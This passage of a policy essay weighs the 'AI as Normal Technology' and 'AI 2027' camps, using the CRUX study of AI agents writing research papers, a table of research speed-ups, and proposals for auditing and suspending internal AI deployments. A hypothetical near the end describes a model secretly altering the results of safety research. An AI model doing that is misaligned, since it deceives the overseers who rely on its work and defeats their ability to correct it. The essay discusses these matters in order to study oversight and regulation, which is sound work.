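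One paper got a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject"). The engineering was good, and better than the project's members had expected. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments with hardly any technical help. Nine of the 11 members who answered a survey question had predicted technical errors that the agents couldn't resolve.

The agents lacked judgment. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both started with their most ambitious ideas and abandoned them after small, inconclusive experiments. Both also spent less than half their budget for the model. The program that reviewed their drafts never recommended acceptance, but they responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. The final papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

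It seems strange that AI could fail at this in the same year it was solving hard problems in mathematics. In May 2026, oliviahelens cited an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and wrote that recent systems were finding new proofs for problems people had worked on for years. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

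A task is checkable if someone can quickly and reliably tell whether the result is right. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a computer can check every step. An AI system can therefore try thousands of approaches and learn from the ones that work. But no program can reliably score the decisions that open-ended research requires, such as which hypotheses deserve attention, what evidence would settle the question, and when to start over.

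The distinction is real, but it may not offer protection for long. Only a finished proof can be checked, and finding one also takes judgment about which approaches to abandon. AI evidently had enough judgment to succeed. Good feedback may explain the difference, in which case companies could try to provide it for research too. The AI reviewers in the CRUX study raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress, because a company could use its verdicts to train better research agents. They can't tell whether these reviewers were reliable, because both papers under review were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

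The graders assessed only two papers, knew that AI had written them, and had their own preferred answers to the questions. However, bias does not easily explain such basic failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems. The result may still become outdated quickly, because companies had released stronger models by December 2026.

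The study does not establish how much of frontier AI development is open-ended. Much of it is improving a known measure, such as a model's accuracy or training cost, which agents are good at. The table shows what would happen if AI did part of the research almost instantly while people did the rest at their old speed.

| Share of the work that AI does almost instantly | Increase in research speed | Time for what used to take a year |
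|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 months |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.4 months |
| 95% | 20 times | About 18 days |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the remaining human work limits how fast AI research can go, and waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips would limit it further. Even within these limits, agents that can't write an acceptable paper might make a company's research several times faster. The CRUX results are therefore good evidence that AI couldn't yet run AI research alone in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't accelerate that research dangerously.

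### What both camps endorse

The two camps have already agreed on much of what should happen inside AI companies. In July 2025, members of both attended a workshop where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a joint statement, published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). In it, the two sides agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans.

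They also agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the world will not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* team thinks this is more likely than not to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it, because they think such a system can't be developed in a laboratory without long experience of the real world. A footnote quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier admission that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

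The statement in Asterisk goes further on safety than the original essay. In it, both camps regard alignment as unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They want independent auditors to examine systems during training as well as at the end. They think rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic, so they want information about capabilities, safety methods and incidents to reach the public quickly.

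They also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centers and technology companies. A law to that effect would limit what an AI company could do with its own model before release. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called regulators' emphasis on AI's use over its development "appropriate," with exceptions such as transparency. The objection therefore applies more to that essay than to what they have since endorsed.

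The statement doesn't specify who would enforce such a limit or how much a model may do before it counts as controlling a company. A model that only writes code to filter training data is clearly not in control, while one that designs, trains and approves its own successor clearly is. Most research will fall between these cases, so someone will have to decide which work counts as control.

The *AI 2027* side has since backed more specific measures. In December 2026, Lifland supported a proposal that companies assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. He also supported mandatory outside testing and evaluators inside companies with nearly the same access as employees. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this as auditing. Lifland also wants a pause, which they reject, and thinks the government should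 be able to block dangerous internal deployments.

Transparency and auditing would close only part of the gap. They would end the secrecy if officials got the information quickly enough. But if a new frontier model arrives about every three months, a quarterly summary might not reach officials until after a model has helped build its successor. An evaluator working inside the company could see the danger much sooner.

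But evaluators also need to be able to report their findings to someone with the power to act on them. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model has been altering the results of safety research, and the company's executives decide to keep using it anyway. Publicity might change their minds, but if it didn't, nobody outside the company would have clear authority under the normal-technology program to make them stop.

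A legislature could supply that authority without licensing every model. It could let a regulator suspend an internal use when an audit finds specified evidence of danger, and require a prompt hearing for the company. California had similar power over Cruise's driverless cars after the accident in San Francisco. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves praise the threat of losing a license as a check on self-driving car companies.
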